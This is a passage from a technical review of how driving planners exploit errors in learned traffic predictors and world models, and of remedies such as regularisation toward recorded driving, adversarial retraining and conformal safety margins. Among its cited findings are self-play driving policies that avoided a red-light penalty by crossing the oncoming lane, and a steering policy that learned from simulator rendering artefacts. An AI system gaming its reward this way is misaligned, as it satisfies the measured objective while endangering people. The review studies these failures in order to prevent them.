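The guarantee also has two conditions that driving does not easily meet. First, it covers only a single decision. If each of ten successive decisions can be five times as likely as in the data, the whole sequence can be 5^10, or about ten million, times as likely, and the car may end up in situations that the recordings hardly contain. Second, the average error has to be the error that would occur if the car itself carried out plans like the recorded ones. Forecasts of recorded merges look accurate partly because the recorded drivers waited for a sign that the van would yield. A car that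 copies the merge without waiting for that sign can have a K of 1 and still get a badly wrong forecast.

### Paying for unusual plans

A softer method charges the planner for moving away from p. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q favours plans that are rare in the data. The planner then minimises

Σ q(a) × ĉ(a) + λ × KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

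The solution is

q*(a) = p(a) × exp(−ĉ(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all plans, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for ĉ(a) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

λ × KL(q‖q*) − λ × ln Z

The last term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*. Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof along these lines in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* and notes that researchers in control theory and language-model training found the result largely independently.

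Lowering λ shifts the planner from imitating the recordings towards choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose drivers in a scene like the earlier one merged 1 time in 1,000 and otherwise stopped, and the predicted costs are 2 for merging and 6 for stopping. The planner merges 5 per cent of the time with λ at 1, and 75 per cent of the time with λ at 0.5. Some planners pick the most probable plan under q* instead of sampling. They minimise ĉ(a) − λ × ln p(a), so each tenfold drop in how often people drove a plan adds 2.3λ to this total.

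How well the penalty protects the planner depends on how the errors are distributed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses a bound on how far a given divergence can shift an average when the tails are thin, meaning that extreme values are very rare. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the shift is at most σ × √(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that picking the best of N draws produces a divergence of at most ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 3.6 for 100 draws. If σ is 0.2, the plan chosen from 100 draws has an expected error of at most 0.54, close to the actual 0.50.

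Exponential weighting is dangerous in blind spots, where the model's errors do not have thin tails. In the blind-spot example, ordinary plans have predicted costs of around 1 and fatal plans have a predicted cost of 0. The planner chooses a fatal plan 0.3 per cent of the time when λ is 1, and 75 per cent of the time when λ is 0.1. Huang and colleagues point out that the ratio q*/p can grow exponentially as λ shrinks, and that for some problems no value of λ achieves the best possible guarantee.

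They replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises the square of the ratio. The solution is then p(a) × max(0, (t − ĉ(a))/λ), with t chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1, and the ratio grows only linearly as predicted cost falls. With λ at 0.1, the planner in the example would choose a fatal plan 1 per cent of the time, but it would also make less use of real differences between plans. In the maths experiment with the weak scoring model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9 per cent, whereas picking the highest-scoring answer had lowered it.

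An exponential weight alone does not keep a search near the data. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) explain in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* that MPPI, one of the planners in the Wall experiment, also weights plans by exp(−ĉ/λ). But MPPI draws its plans around its current guess and recentres them every round, so the weights limit how far the search moves in each round, but not how far it ends up from recorded driving.

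### Fixed proposals

Many driving planners restrict the search by scoring a fixed list of candidate trajectories. A list of N proposals has at most N scoring errors, and the planner can't create new ones by adjusting a proposal. But the bound of N on the density ratio applies only if the proposals are sampled from recorded driving. A list that engineers build from rules may contain manoeuvres that no driver in the data attempted.

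The executed plan can also never be better than the best one on the list. Distelzweig and colleagues add that planners of this kind generate their proposals before they have any forecast, so the forecast affects which plan is chosen but not the plans themselves. Lengthening the list takes much more computation if the predictor has to run once per proposal. Learning the proposals from recordings is difficult because lane keeping dominates the data. In interactive scenarios, sets of learned proposals did worse than a simple lane-following planner.

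### Removing noise from a plan

Boney and colleagues, whose gradient-based planner violated the pressure limit in a simulated reactor, added a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories. Ideally, they would subtract a multiple of −ln p from the predicted return, but p is hard to learn when a plan has many dimensions. They used a denoising autoencoder instead. This is a network that receives recorded data with random noise added and learns to restore the original. Let x be a short window of consecutive states and actions, and g(x) the network's output. For noise with variance σ², the best possible denoiser satisfies

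g(x) = x + σ² × (derivative of ln p at x)

where p is the distribution of the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards more familiar windows, and the planner subtracts a multiple of ‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return. Because each window contains states as well as actions, the penalty can apply to a familiar action in a strange place, such as a slight left turn beside a parked lorry.

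The team compared the reward that the model predicted with the reward the simulator gave for the same actions. For the running robot, the two differed greatly under gradient-based planning but stayed close once the team added the penalty. With CEM, the gap was smaller but still visible. Over full episodes, the penalty raised gradient-based planning from complete failure to an average return of about 12,800. It raised CEM's average from about 11,000 to 13,000, although CEM's results varied by roughly 3,000 either way. In the reactor, the plan with the penalty reached its production target in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controller, and the real outcome stayed close to the forecast.

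Boney and colleagues recognise that a planner could also exploit the penalty network. They argue that a denoiser is safe from this because it learns the slope of ln p directly. The argument is unconvincing because the slope can be zero where p is very low. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right. Halfway between the two groups, the corrections towards each cancel, so an ideal denoiser would leave a plan to drive straight at the obstacle unchanged and the penalty would be zero. The scoring rule would have to reject that plan.

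The penalty also discouraged exploration. On the running robot, the method learned faster than its rival at first but stopped improving after about ten episodes, and the rival eventually overtook it.

### Sampling plans from a diffusion model

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* that an ordinary optimiser applied to a learned model tends to find adversarial examples instead of good trajectories. They suggest this is why many researchers had settled for weak searches such as random sampling and the cross-entropy method (CEM).

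Their method, Diffuser, merges the predictor and the planner. Its diffusion model generates whole trajectories, states and actions together. Planning means sampling from a distribution proportional to

p(τ) × h(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, p is the learned distribution of recorded trajectories and h is larger for better ones. If h is the exponential of the return, this is the KL solution with λ equal to 1.

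To make a plan, the program starts from random noise. At each step it computes a slightly less noisy trajectory, shifts it toward a higher return, as estimated by a second network, and resets the first state to the robot's current state. After the last step, the robot executes the first action and the program starts again.

Diffuser averaged 77.5 across nine D4RL datasets, slightly below the Trajectory Transformer's 78.9 but above MOReL (72.9), plain imitation (51.9) and MOPO (42.1). The most telling result is that the same diffusion model did no better than random behaviour when MPPI used it as an ordinary predictor. So the way Diffuser searches mattered more than the accuracy of its forecasts. Diffuser also beat MPPI in a set of mazes, averaging 120 to MPPI's 16, but this is weaker evidence about exploitation because MPPI had the true dynamics there and so had no prediction errors to exploit.

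Diffuser was not designed for traffic, where sampling whole trajectories would again let the planner choose chance outcomes as well as the car's actions. Suppose recorded drivers merged and stopped equally often, and the van braked in 30 per cent of merges. Merging has a cost of 2 if the van brakes and 100 if it doesn't, and stopping has a cost of 6. Sampling from p × h then produces a merge with a braking van 94 per cent of the time. The car can carry out its part of that trajectory, but the van will still brake in only 30 per cent of merges.

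### A driving prior combined with a goal

Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, applied the idea to driving. They trained a network on 25 hours of expert driving in the CARLA simulator to estimate q(s | φ), the likelihood that an expert would drive trajectory s given the sensor data φ. The planner then searches by gradient for the trajectory that maximises

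log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ)

The second term measures how well the trajectory meets a goal G, such as reaching one of several points on the route. The full objective has the form of predicted cost minus λ × ln p, with the sign reversed and λ equal to 1. Robust imitative planning uses the lowest of several such likelihoods.

In a town that was not in the training data, with other traffic on the road, the best version reached its destination without a collision in every test and spent 0.1 per cent of the time in the wrong lane. A conventional planner with a learned model and the same inputs succeeded in 48 per cent of tests and spent 21 per cent of the time in the wrong lane. The comparison does not isolate the effect of exploiting model errors, because the conventional planner's scoring rule was based on obstacles and may have put too little weight on staying in lane.

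In a harder test, the team placed every goal point on the wrong side of the road and loosened the goal term so that the prior could outweigh it. The car completed all ten drives in the training town and seven of ten in the new one. The prior largely kept the car out of the wrong lane, where it spent at most 3.2 per cent of the time.

It also allowed behaviour that no expert had shown. When the team added a cost for simulated potholes, the car hit 10 of 230 in the training town, compared with 177 without the cost, mostly by driving nearer the centre line. In the new town it hit 35 of 154, compared with 82 without the cost. However, only seven of ten drives there succeeded with the pothole cost, while all ten succeeded without it.

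The rate of red-light violations was 54 to 56 per cent when the plan had to end inside a given region, but 6 to 12 per cent when the goal only encouraged the car to approach certain points. The rate may be higher with the stricter goal because the plan must reach the region even where an expert would stop, however unlikely that plan is under the prior.

### INTERACT step by step

The planner that Distelzweig and colleagues published in September 2026 also limits how far its search can move, but it measures the distance from a starting manoeuvre of its own and not from recorded driving. It works in four steps:

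1. It builds possible manoeuvres from the map. Smooth curves lead from the car's position to points on its own and neighbouring lanes, with nearer points giving more urgent lane changes. Each path comes with five target speeds. A simple vehicle model turns the results into drivable trajectories, and the program keeps five that differ widely, including the best-scoring one. These are the anchors.
2. It runs the SMART traffic model once for each anchor. SMART generates movement in half-second pieces. After each piece, the program replaces the car's sampled movement with the anchor's, so the other road users respond to the anchor.
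3. It refines each anchor with CEM while holding that forecast fixed. The search maximises the plan's score minus λ times its average distance from the anchor.
4. It compares the five refined plans by score alone, without the distance penalty, and executes the best.

The method assumes that other drivers respond to what a car appears to be trying to do, not to its exact path. If so, a forecast for one lane change should also hold for slightly different versions of it. This is plausible in open traffic but less so in a tight gap, where half a metre can determine whether another driver brakes.

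The results come from nuPlan and from interPlan, a set of hand-built scenarios with parked vehicles, jaywalkers and dense lane changes. Scores are out of 100. PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that assumes constant speeds. BIBeR-CV is a version of BIBeR that first filters plans with constant-speed forecasts. TerraZero is a policy trained by self-play.

| Test | INTERACT | Best other planner | PDM-Closed |
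|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, Val14 | 93.18 | 94.19 (TerraZero) | 92.12 |
| nuPlan, random | 92.48 | 93.01 (BIBeR-CV) | 91.63 |
| nuPlan, hard | 85.28 | 83.00 (BIBeR-CV) | 75.19 |
| nuPlan, interactive | 94.65 | 91.50 (PDM-Closed) | 91.50 |
| interPlan, 80 scenarios | 58.29 | 70.87 (TerraZero) | 41.88 |
| interPlan, 30 lane changes | 89.07 | 84.53 (BIBeR-CV) | 61.55 |
| interPlan, all 335 scenarios | 79.11 | 71.31 (TerraZero) | not given |

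INTERACT scores highest on four of the seven tests, mostly those with more interaction. Its margin over PDM-Closed on the hard scenarios is partly an artefact of selection, because the benchmark's designers picked the scenarios where PDM-Closed had scored worst.

On both test sets where the team varied λ, the default of 0.1 gave the best overall score. Removing the penalty also made the lane changes riskier, lowering their time-to-collision score by 6.7 points. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced progress on the hard scenarios by 2.5 points and did not improve safety further. Even with the default penalty, the search slightly reduced safety on the hard scenarios, where the unrefined anchors scored 2.9 points higher on time to collision but 7.4 points lower on progress. Using more than five anchors led to more at-fault collisions. The optimizer's curse would produce this pattern, but riskier manoeuvres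 among the extra anchors could also explain it.

The penalty keeps a frozen forecast of reactions usable while the plan changes, but it does not ensure that the anchor resembles recorded driving. The anchors come from map geometry, so one may cut in front of the van at an angle and speed that no recorded driver tried. A plan that follows this anchor exactly has zero distance from it, so the planner accepts SMART's forecast without penalty. The density-ratio guarantee does not apply, because nothing keeps the anchors close to p.

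INTERACT also sets λ to zero for any anchor that leads to a collision in its own forecast, so that CEM can search freely for a plan that avoids the collision. But the other drivers in that forecast are still responding to the original anchor, so the search has the most freedom in the cases where the frozen forecast is least likely to remain valid.

### What the restriction costs

A planner that stays close to recorded driving gives up good plans that people rarely drove. If an emergency calls for a swerve that makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded plans, a planner that draws 100 plans will consider it only 1 per cent of the time. A sample of 10,000 plans would usually include it, but K could then also be 10,000.

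A soft penalty handles this better. With λ at 1, it adds 9.2 to the cost of a plan with that frequency, which is small next to a predicted collision cost of 100, so the car would still swerve. But the planner can't distinguish a real benefit from a wrongly predicted one. If a faulty forecast made an equally rare swerve score 90 points better than braking, the car would swerve then too. Raising λ enough to prevent the mistaken swerve would also prevent the necessary one.

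Imitation-based planners do poorly in situations that recordings rarely cover. Diffusion Planner, which learns to generate trajectories from recorded driving, scored 82.80 on Val14 but 25.76 on the 80 interPlan scenarios. Those scenarios are hard for other planners too, since PDM-Closed, which does not imitate recorded driving, fell from 92.12 to 41.88.

Recorded drivers also speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and a prior fitted to their driving gives these common faults high probability. A good scoring rule can correct some of these faults, but only those it measures. On recordings of a hopping robot that was still learning, imitation scored 18.1, while Diffuser scored 93.6 because its guidance favoured the better parts of the data. Removing bad driving from the data instead would also remove many of the near misses and collisions from which a predictor could learn the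 consequences of dangerous plans.

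## Retraining the predictor on the plans the search finds

Recordings of good driving rarely show where a dangerous plan leads, but executing the planner's own plans could. The system executes the plan it chose, records what happens and retrains the predictor on the result. If the predictor wrongly predicted that a van would brake, the data now include a merge in which it didn't, and similar merges should score worse with the retrained predictor. The next search finds another plan, which may exploit a different error, and the system repeats the process.

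The planner's search makes this loop efficient. In the earlier blind-spot example, a planner that compares 100 plans runs into a blind spot almost 100 times as often as a car that picks plans at random, so the new data concentrate on the errors that affect the planner most. Finding each error takes a little computing time in a simulator but involves a crash on the road.

The loop corrects optimistic errors much better than pessimistic ones. The planner tends to choose plans that the predictor rates too highly, and their outcomes reveal the error. But it avoids plans that the predictor rates too low, so the loop never collects the data that would correct those ratings.

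If the recordings are fixed, the predictor cannot be retrained on what happens when the search's plans are carried out. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a world model's accuracy is then certain only on average over the stored experience, and that the model can become unreliable once a policy differs substantially from the one that collected the data. For robots, new data can often be collected. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains a robot's policy inside a world model and feeds the updated policy's attempts back into that model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. For cars, *ReSim* says that collecting diverse examples of hazardous driving in the real world is infeasible.

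### The model-simulator gap under two planners

Agrawal and colleagues tested the loop on simulated tasks, where a failed plan does no damage. They used DINO-WM, the world model that forecasts image features, and measured the model-simulator gap, the true cost minus the predicted cost, as

Δ = ‖Φ(s_final) − z_goal‖² − ‖ẑ_final − z_goal‖²

Here Φ converts an image of the simulator's final state into features, z_goal holds the features of the goal image, and ẑ_final is the model's prediction of the final features.

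On 50 new trajectories in PointMaze, gradient-based planning lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap between them grew during optimisation. CEM lowered both and left almost no gap, but the Wall experiment showed that it can exploit such models on other tasks.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest two causes. Gradient steps may carry the plan into states outside the training distribution. The predicted cost may also vary so unevenly with the actions that the planner gets stuck in poor local minima. This can happen because training a model to predict the next state does not ensure that its derivatives are useful. They designed a retraining method for each cause.

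### Correcting the planner's trajectories

Online world modelling addresses the unfamiliar states. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as the start and the goal.
2. Plan a sequence of actions between them by gradient.
3. Run those actions in the simulator and record the states that really follow.
4. Add the corrected trajectory to the data and continue training the model to predict the next state.

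The method adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which a policy learns from an expert's corrections in the states the policy itself reaches. Here the simulator, in place of the expert, supplies the correct next state.

### Training on the worst small change

Adversarial world modelling addresses the uneven cost and needs no simulator. It alters the recorded inputs slightly, in whatever way most increases the model's error, and trains on the altered inputs:

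min over θ of E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f_θ(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_{t+1}‖² ]

θ is the model's weights, z_t and a_t are the recorded features and action, and δ_z and δ_a are the changes to them. No entry of δ_z may exceed ε_z in size, and no entry of δ_a may exceed ε_a. The program sets both limits in proportion to the standard deviation of the features and actions in the data.

A training step begins by adding a random change, within the limits, to the recorded inputs. The program computes the derivative of the error with respect to each entry of the change, moves that entry by 1.25ε in the direction that raises the error, and clips the result to the range from −ε to ε. Suppose ε_a is 0.02, a recorded action is 0.30 and the random change is +0.005. If a larger action raises the error, the move increases the change to +0.030, clipping reduces it to +0.020, and the model trains on an action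 of 0.32. The program then adjusts the weights to bring the model's prediction from the altered inputs closer to the recorded next state.

This training procedure adapts the method that Goodfellow and colleagues used to fool image classifiers. Each update needs two backward passes through the network instead of one. Using two or three steps to search for a more harmful change took longer and did not consistently improve the results.

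The training target stays the same even though an action of 0.32 would have led to a slightly different state. The method therefore trains the model to make similar forecasts for similar inputs, which leaves fewer small errors for a gradient search to exploit. It doesn't add any new information about the world.

### Results by task

The table gives success rates in per cent, except for Rope and Granular, where it gives a similarity score out of 100. In those two tasks, a robot arm pushes a rope or loose particles into shape.

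| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online retraining | Gradient, adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not tested | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Rope | 17.7 | not tested | 39.5 | 39.5 |

Adversarial retraining improved gradient-based planning on all six tasks. Each success rate comes from 50 trials, so the 16-point gain on PushT amounts to eight more successes. The gains on PointMaze and Reacher are less likely to be due to chance. All the planners replanned after every step, so a trial could succeed even if its first plan would have failed.

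On PushT, gradient-based planning took from seconds to a couple of minutes to optimise one plan on a single graphics processor, compared with a few minutes to over half an hour for CEM. Agrawal and colleagues report that, overall, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM while taking 10 per cent of the time. They add that it isn't yet clear whether the method would run fast enough on a real robot.

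A further test of the method used recordings of people moving about, where each action is 48 numbers describing a change of body pose. Adversarial retraining brought the planned pose closer to the target on longer plans. CEM did worse than both gradient planners on the longest plans.

Online retraining, the direct version of the loop, brought no improvement on PushT or Wall. Agrawal and colleagues found that it did not reduce the gap between the model and the simulator and hardly changed the shape of the predicted cost around good plans. Adversarial retraining reduced the gap and made the predicted cost smoother around those plans. They conclude that the optimisation also has to become easier, because covering more states with data is not enough.

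That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited to three tasks and a single training pass over 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories. More rounds of planning and retraining might have worked better. On PointMaze, where the gap was measured, online retraining raised success by 20 points without closing the gap, so the gap can't be the only factor in success. Retraining also produces a new model with new errors, which the trajectories planned with the old model may not cover.

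Smoothing could be a drawback in traffic. In a tight gap, the correct forecast sometimes changes sharply with a small change in the plan, and a model trained to give nearly the same forecast for slightly different merges could miss this.

### The merge that the car never tried

In an older experiment on human-robot interaction (HRI), the loop failed because of pessimism. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared ways for a robot car to learn a model of a human driver. A program that weighed progress against collisions, lane-keeping and comfort simulated the human. The robot car drove in the middle lane of three, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. The human drove behind it, in the middle or left lane. The best plan was to merge left in front of the human, who would make room. The robot could also wait for the human to pass,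 but that would take longer.

One of the models was a black box, a neural network that forecasts the human's actions from the recent past and the robot's plan. It started with data of the human driving alone. Swamy and colleagues then gave it data from three sources:

- **Off-policy data** came from drives in which the robot kept a constant speed near the human. The robot's plans did not improve.
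- **On-policy data** came from the robot's own drives, alternating between driving and retraining, as in the self-correcting loop. The plans still did not improve.
- **Idealised data** added drives by a planner that already knew how the human would react. With these the robot's reward rose substantially, though on average the car still let the human pass first.

On-policy data failed because the planner never tried the merge that could have shown the human making room. The network did not initially predict that the human would respond to the robot, so the planner let the human pass. Every new recording then showed the robot waiting, and more driving of the same kind could not correct the forecast.

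A rival model assumed that the human was pursuing goals, such as avoiding collisions, and learned only how much weight each goal had. It predicted from the start that the human would make room, and it needed about a tenth as much data as the black box. In this test, its assumptions matched the simulated human exactly. In another test, where the human tried to stay in front of the robot, the model wrongly predicted that the human would slow down. The robot merged aggressively and earned more reward than it did with the black box. Swamy and colleagues warn that better predictions do not always lead to better plans, and that their results come from one task with hypothetical human behaviour.

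To escape this trap, a car would sometimes have to attempt merges that its predictor expects to fail. When the best plan for the robot is also what people do, Swamy and colleagues suggest using recordings of people interacting with each other instead. Such recordings contain merges, but they have the bias described earlier and overstate how readily other drivers yield.

### Simulated drivers in place of people

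Correcting a forecast of how people will react requires observing real reactions or simulating them. In Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, the simulator's outcomes were correct by definition. A traffic simulator can be wrong about how real drivers would react, because its simulated drivers follow either rules that engineers wrote or a model learned from recordings.

The usual rule-based driver is the intelligent driver model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) object in *When Planners Meet Reality* that it only follows the vehicle ahead and cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, which can hide a planner's weaknesses. A van driven by this model would ignore the merging car until the car was in its lane.

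Scores depend heavily on the choice of simulated driver. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the rule-based drivers in nuPlan with learned ones and replayed the recorded human driving among them. On randomly chosen scenarios, the human driving's score rose from 75.9 to 94.3. Diffusion Planner rose from 83.2 to 88.5, while a planner that itself uses the intelligent driver model fell from 72.4 to 70.8. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues found instead that planners score higher in rule-based traffic than in learned traffic. The same paper attributes part of such shifts to scoring rules that compare the car with the recorded human path.

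Learned drivers also have faults that a policy can exploit. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) examines a scene in which a light turns yellow. When the learned traffic model controls every vehicle, the ego vehicle and the car behind it both drive through the junction. If the ego vehicle instead stops, as it did in the recording, the car behind does not react and hits it. A policy trained with this model to avoid collisions could learn to drive through yellow lights.

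The team measured how often this kind of confusion occurs. They simulated Waymo scenes twice, once with the model controlling every road user and once with the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path, and counted the scenes where realism dropped by more than 0.05 on a standard score.

| Traffic model | Realism score | Scenes with confusion |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
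| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 7.2% |

GUMP looks more realistic than TrafficBots but was confused twice as often. Schofield and colleagues argue that a model that controls every vehicle during training can learn to coordinate all their movements, and then fails when one vehicle doesn't move as coordinated. To address this, they use control dropout, which makes a random tenth of the vehicles follow their recorded paths during training. They attribute SMART's low rate of confusion to training that always starts from recorded movements rather than the model's own forecasts.

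The study measures the opportunity for exploitation but not the resulting damage, because it did not train a policy in any of these models. Its test also replays paths that people drove, so SMART's 0.6 per cent is weak evidence of how the model would do on plans that a search has found. Planners that used a smaller version of SMART did collide in the slip-road test described earlier.

### Policies trained inside learned models

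Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, measured the damage directly. They took a policy trained by imitation and refined it by reinforcement learning inside I²-World, a world model that forecasts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied. I²-World had been trained only on safe driving and was optimistic in the same way as Vista and GEM. Given a path onto a lawn, for example, such a model may predict asphalt in place of the grass.

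The policy's score on NavSim, a driving benchmark, fell from 88.1 to 85.3 out of 100, even though the training method also rewards the policy for staying close to its original plans. Adding artificial failures to the world model's training data raised the score to 89.1, and further changes to the model and the reward brought it to 89.8.

The program makes the failures by bending the car's path in a recorded scene towards a point off the road, a solid object or the expected position of another vehicle. It then shifts the recorded surroundings to show how they would look from the new path. The team made 1,800 such clips and drew a fifth of the training samples from them.

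In these clips, the other road users keep following their recorded movements even as the car drives into them. The world model can learn from the clips that solid objects do not vanish, but not how a driver would respond to being cut off. Testing on NavSim, which Yan and colleagues themselves describe as non-interactive, cannot reveal this gap. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* also adds artificial accidents to its training data. Some come from a video generator and others from the CARLA simulator, where engineers disturb the behaviour of the ego vehicle or of a car next to it. The drivers reacting in these accidents are again simulated.

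Testing a policy in a different simulator offers some protection, because a policy that has exploited one set of simulated drivers should do worse among others. *PerlAD* (2026) trains its policy against a learned model of how other road users react and tests it on Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark, where it reports the best results so far. Such a test would still miss faults common to both simulators.

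The company comma.ai has put such policies on the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two steering policies, one trained in a learned video model and the other in a simulator that redraws recorded images from a shifted viewpoint. Redrawing leaves distortions that grow with the shift. The policy trained in the simulator learned to infer which way to steer from these distortions, which real camera images don't contain. The team countered this by adding noise that limits the policy to roughly 700 bits of information from the images.

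Both policies passed nearly all of 44 tests in a third simulator, while a policy trained only on recordings passed 13. The recordings-only policy had the lowest error on held-out recordings, so anyone choosing among the three by this usual measure of accuracy would have chosen the one that did worst in the simulator tests. Over about two months, 500 users of the company's driver-assistance system made about 87,000 trips with the two simulator-trained policies. The system steered for 48 per cent of the distance with one and 52 per cent with the other.

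These trips show that a policy trained in a learned model can steer a real car under a driver's supervision. They don't test forecasts of other drivers' reactions, because a conventional cruise control set the speed. Goff and colleagues acknowledge that in the redrawn images, a neighbouring driver does not react when the car swerves towards that driver. The video model had a milder fault, showing a smaller sideways drift than the half metre the team commanded.

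Another approach is to retrain the simulated drivers along with the policy. In *DriveZero* (2026), copies of the policy control some of the background vehicles, and the rest replay recordings or follow rules. The copies respond to the car, but they learn from the reward rather than from human driving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that policies trained this way failed to yield at stop lines and crosswalks, and avoided the penalty for running a red light by crossing through the oncoming lane. A predictor retrained on this traffic would learn when copies of the policy give way, which may differ from when people do.

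## Failure detectors and statistical guarantees when the planner changes the data

Retraining never removes every error, so a planner also needs an allowance for the errors that remain. The predictor's own confidence is a poor basis for this allowance, because it is high for some of the worst errors. Conformal prediction bases the allowance on measured errors and provides a mathematical guarantee. But the guarantee holds only while new errors come from the same distribution as the measured ones, and a planner changes that distribution when it influences traffic or searches through many forecasts. Failure detectors look for harmful forecast errors while the car is driving, or afterwards in its logs, rather than setting an allowance in advance.

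### A margin from measured errors

Engineers run the finished predictor on n scenes that they held out of training and measure how far each forecast was from what happened. They choose δ, the failure rate they can accept, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The safety margin is the error in position

⌈(n + 1) × (1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 m, a new forecast from the same source will be off by at most 1.4 m with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

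The proof uses the new error's rank among all 100 errors. If the new error comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and it stays within the margin if it takes one of the first 90. The proof requires only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds for any error distribution and any predictor, though a poor predictor gets a larger margin. With fewer than nine scenes, the required rank is beyond the end of the list, so the margin is infinite.

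The 90 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 99 scenes, the figure for a particular set is typically within about three points of 90. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) keeps one calibration set fixed while the car drives, so it uses a stricter guarantee that the figure for that set reaches the target with a chosen high probability.

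The figure is also an average over scenes. If merges make up 5 per cent of the scenes, a margin could fail in every merge and still hold 90 per cent of the time overall, provided it held in about 95 per cent of the other scenes.

### The margin inside a planner

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such margins into a planner that replans as it goes. The planner forecasts where nearby pedestrians will be and considers only paths that satisfy

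distance to the forecast position ≥ ε + C

at each step it looks ahead. Here ε is the required safety distance and C is the margin for that step. If a pedestrian ends up within C of the forecast position, the car is at least ε away.

To keep the chance of any failure over a drive of T steps to at most δ, the team allows each step a failure rate of δ/T, since the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. In a CARLA simulator test, δ was 0.05 and T was 30, so each margin had to hold 99.83 per cent of the time. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, each margin was the second-largest error in the set.

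The simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs, within the 5 per cent that the theory allows. The runs don't strictly test the theorem, because the team let the planner violate the margin, with a penalty, when no path satisfied it. For each look-ahead, the team also used the smallest of the margins calculated at different times.

The theorem assumes that the car's actions do not change how the pedestrians move. This was true in the test because the team had collected the pedestrians' trajectories beforehand. Lindemann and colleagues argue that it is approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. It is false for the merge in front of the van, which works only if the van's driver reacts.

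### How a planner invalidates the guarantee

If engineers calibrate the margin on recorded merges, in which the van was usually already yielding, the margin will be too small for a car that merges without waiting for a sign that the van will yield, and the 90 per cent guarantee will no longer hold. Traffic can also change for reasons unrelated to the planner. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among these reasons, and uses robust margins that allow for differences between calibration and deployment conditions.

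Selection can break the guarantee even if nobody reacts to the car. In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans with independent errors, there is a 90 per cent chance that the predictor underestimates any one plan's cost by no more than 0.26. But the planner picks the plan with the largest underestimate, which averages 0.50. That underestimate is within 0.26 only if all 100 are, which has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Adding the same margin to every plan's predicted cost would not change which plan the planner picks.

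Lindemann and colleagues' planner avoids this problem because its forecast doesn't depend on the plan. If the pedestrian stays within the margin around that forecast, every path that satisfies the constraint is safe, no matter how many paths the planner compares. With ego-conditioned prediction, each plan has its own forecast and its own error.

One remedy is to split the allowed failure rate δ among the plans, as Lindemann and colleagues split it among the steps. INTERACT scores 1,200 plans per decision, so a total failure rate of 10 per cent would require at least 11,999 calibration scenes with known outcomes for plans of that kind.

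*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates on the selected plan instead. It runs the whole procedure on each calibration scene, including the choice among candidates, and compares the chosen trajectory's estimated clearance with the clearance that resulted, so the measured errors include the effect of selection. The method treats a whole drive as one unit because moments from the same drive resemble each other. Engineers must finalize the procedure before calibration. If they later let the planner compare more candidates, the old margin no longer applies. If the calibration drives are recordings of people driving, the traffic responded to the human driver's path rather than the selected one.

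*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the calibration data because the same data was also used to help choose the policy. However, reweighting cannot provide information about plans that are absent from the data.

Calibrating the margin on the car's own drives is circular, because the margin determines the plan and the plan determines the forecast errors used to set the margin. A large margin keeps the car far from a pedestrian, who then hardly reacts, so the forecasts are accurate. These small errors justify a smaller margin, but with that margin the car passes closer, the pedestrian reacts more, and the errors grow.

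### Adjusting the margin during the drive

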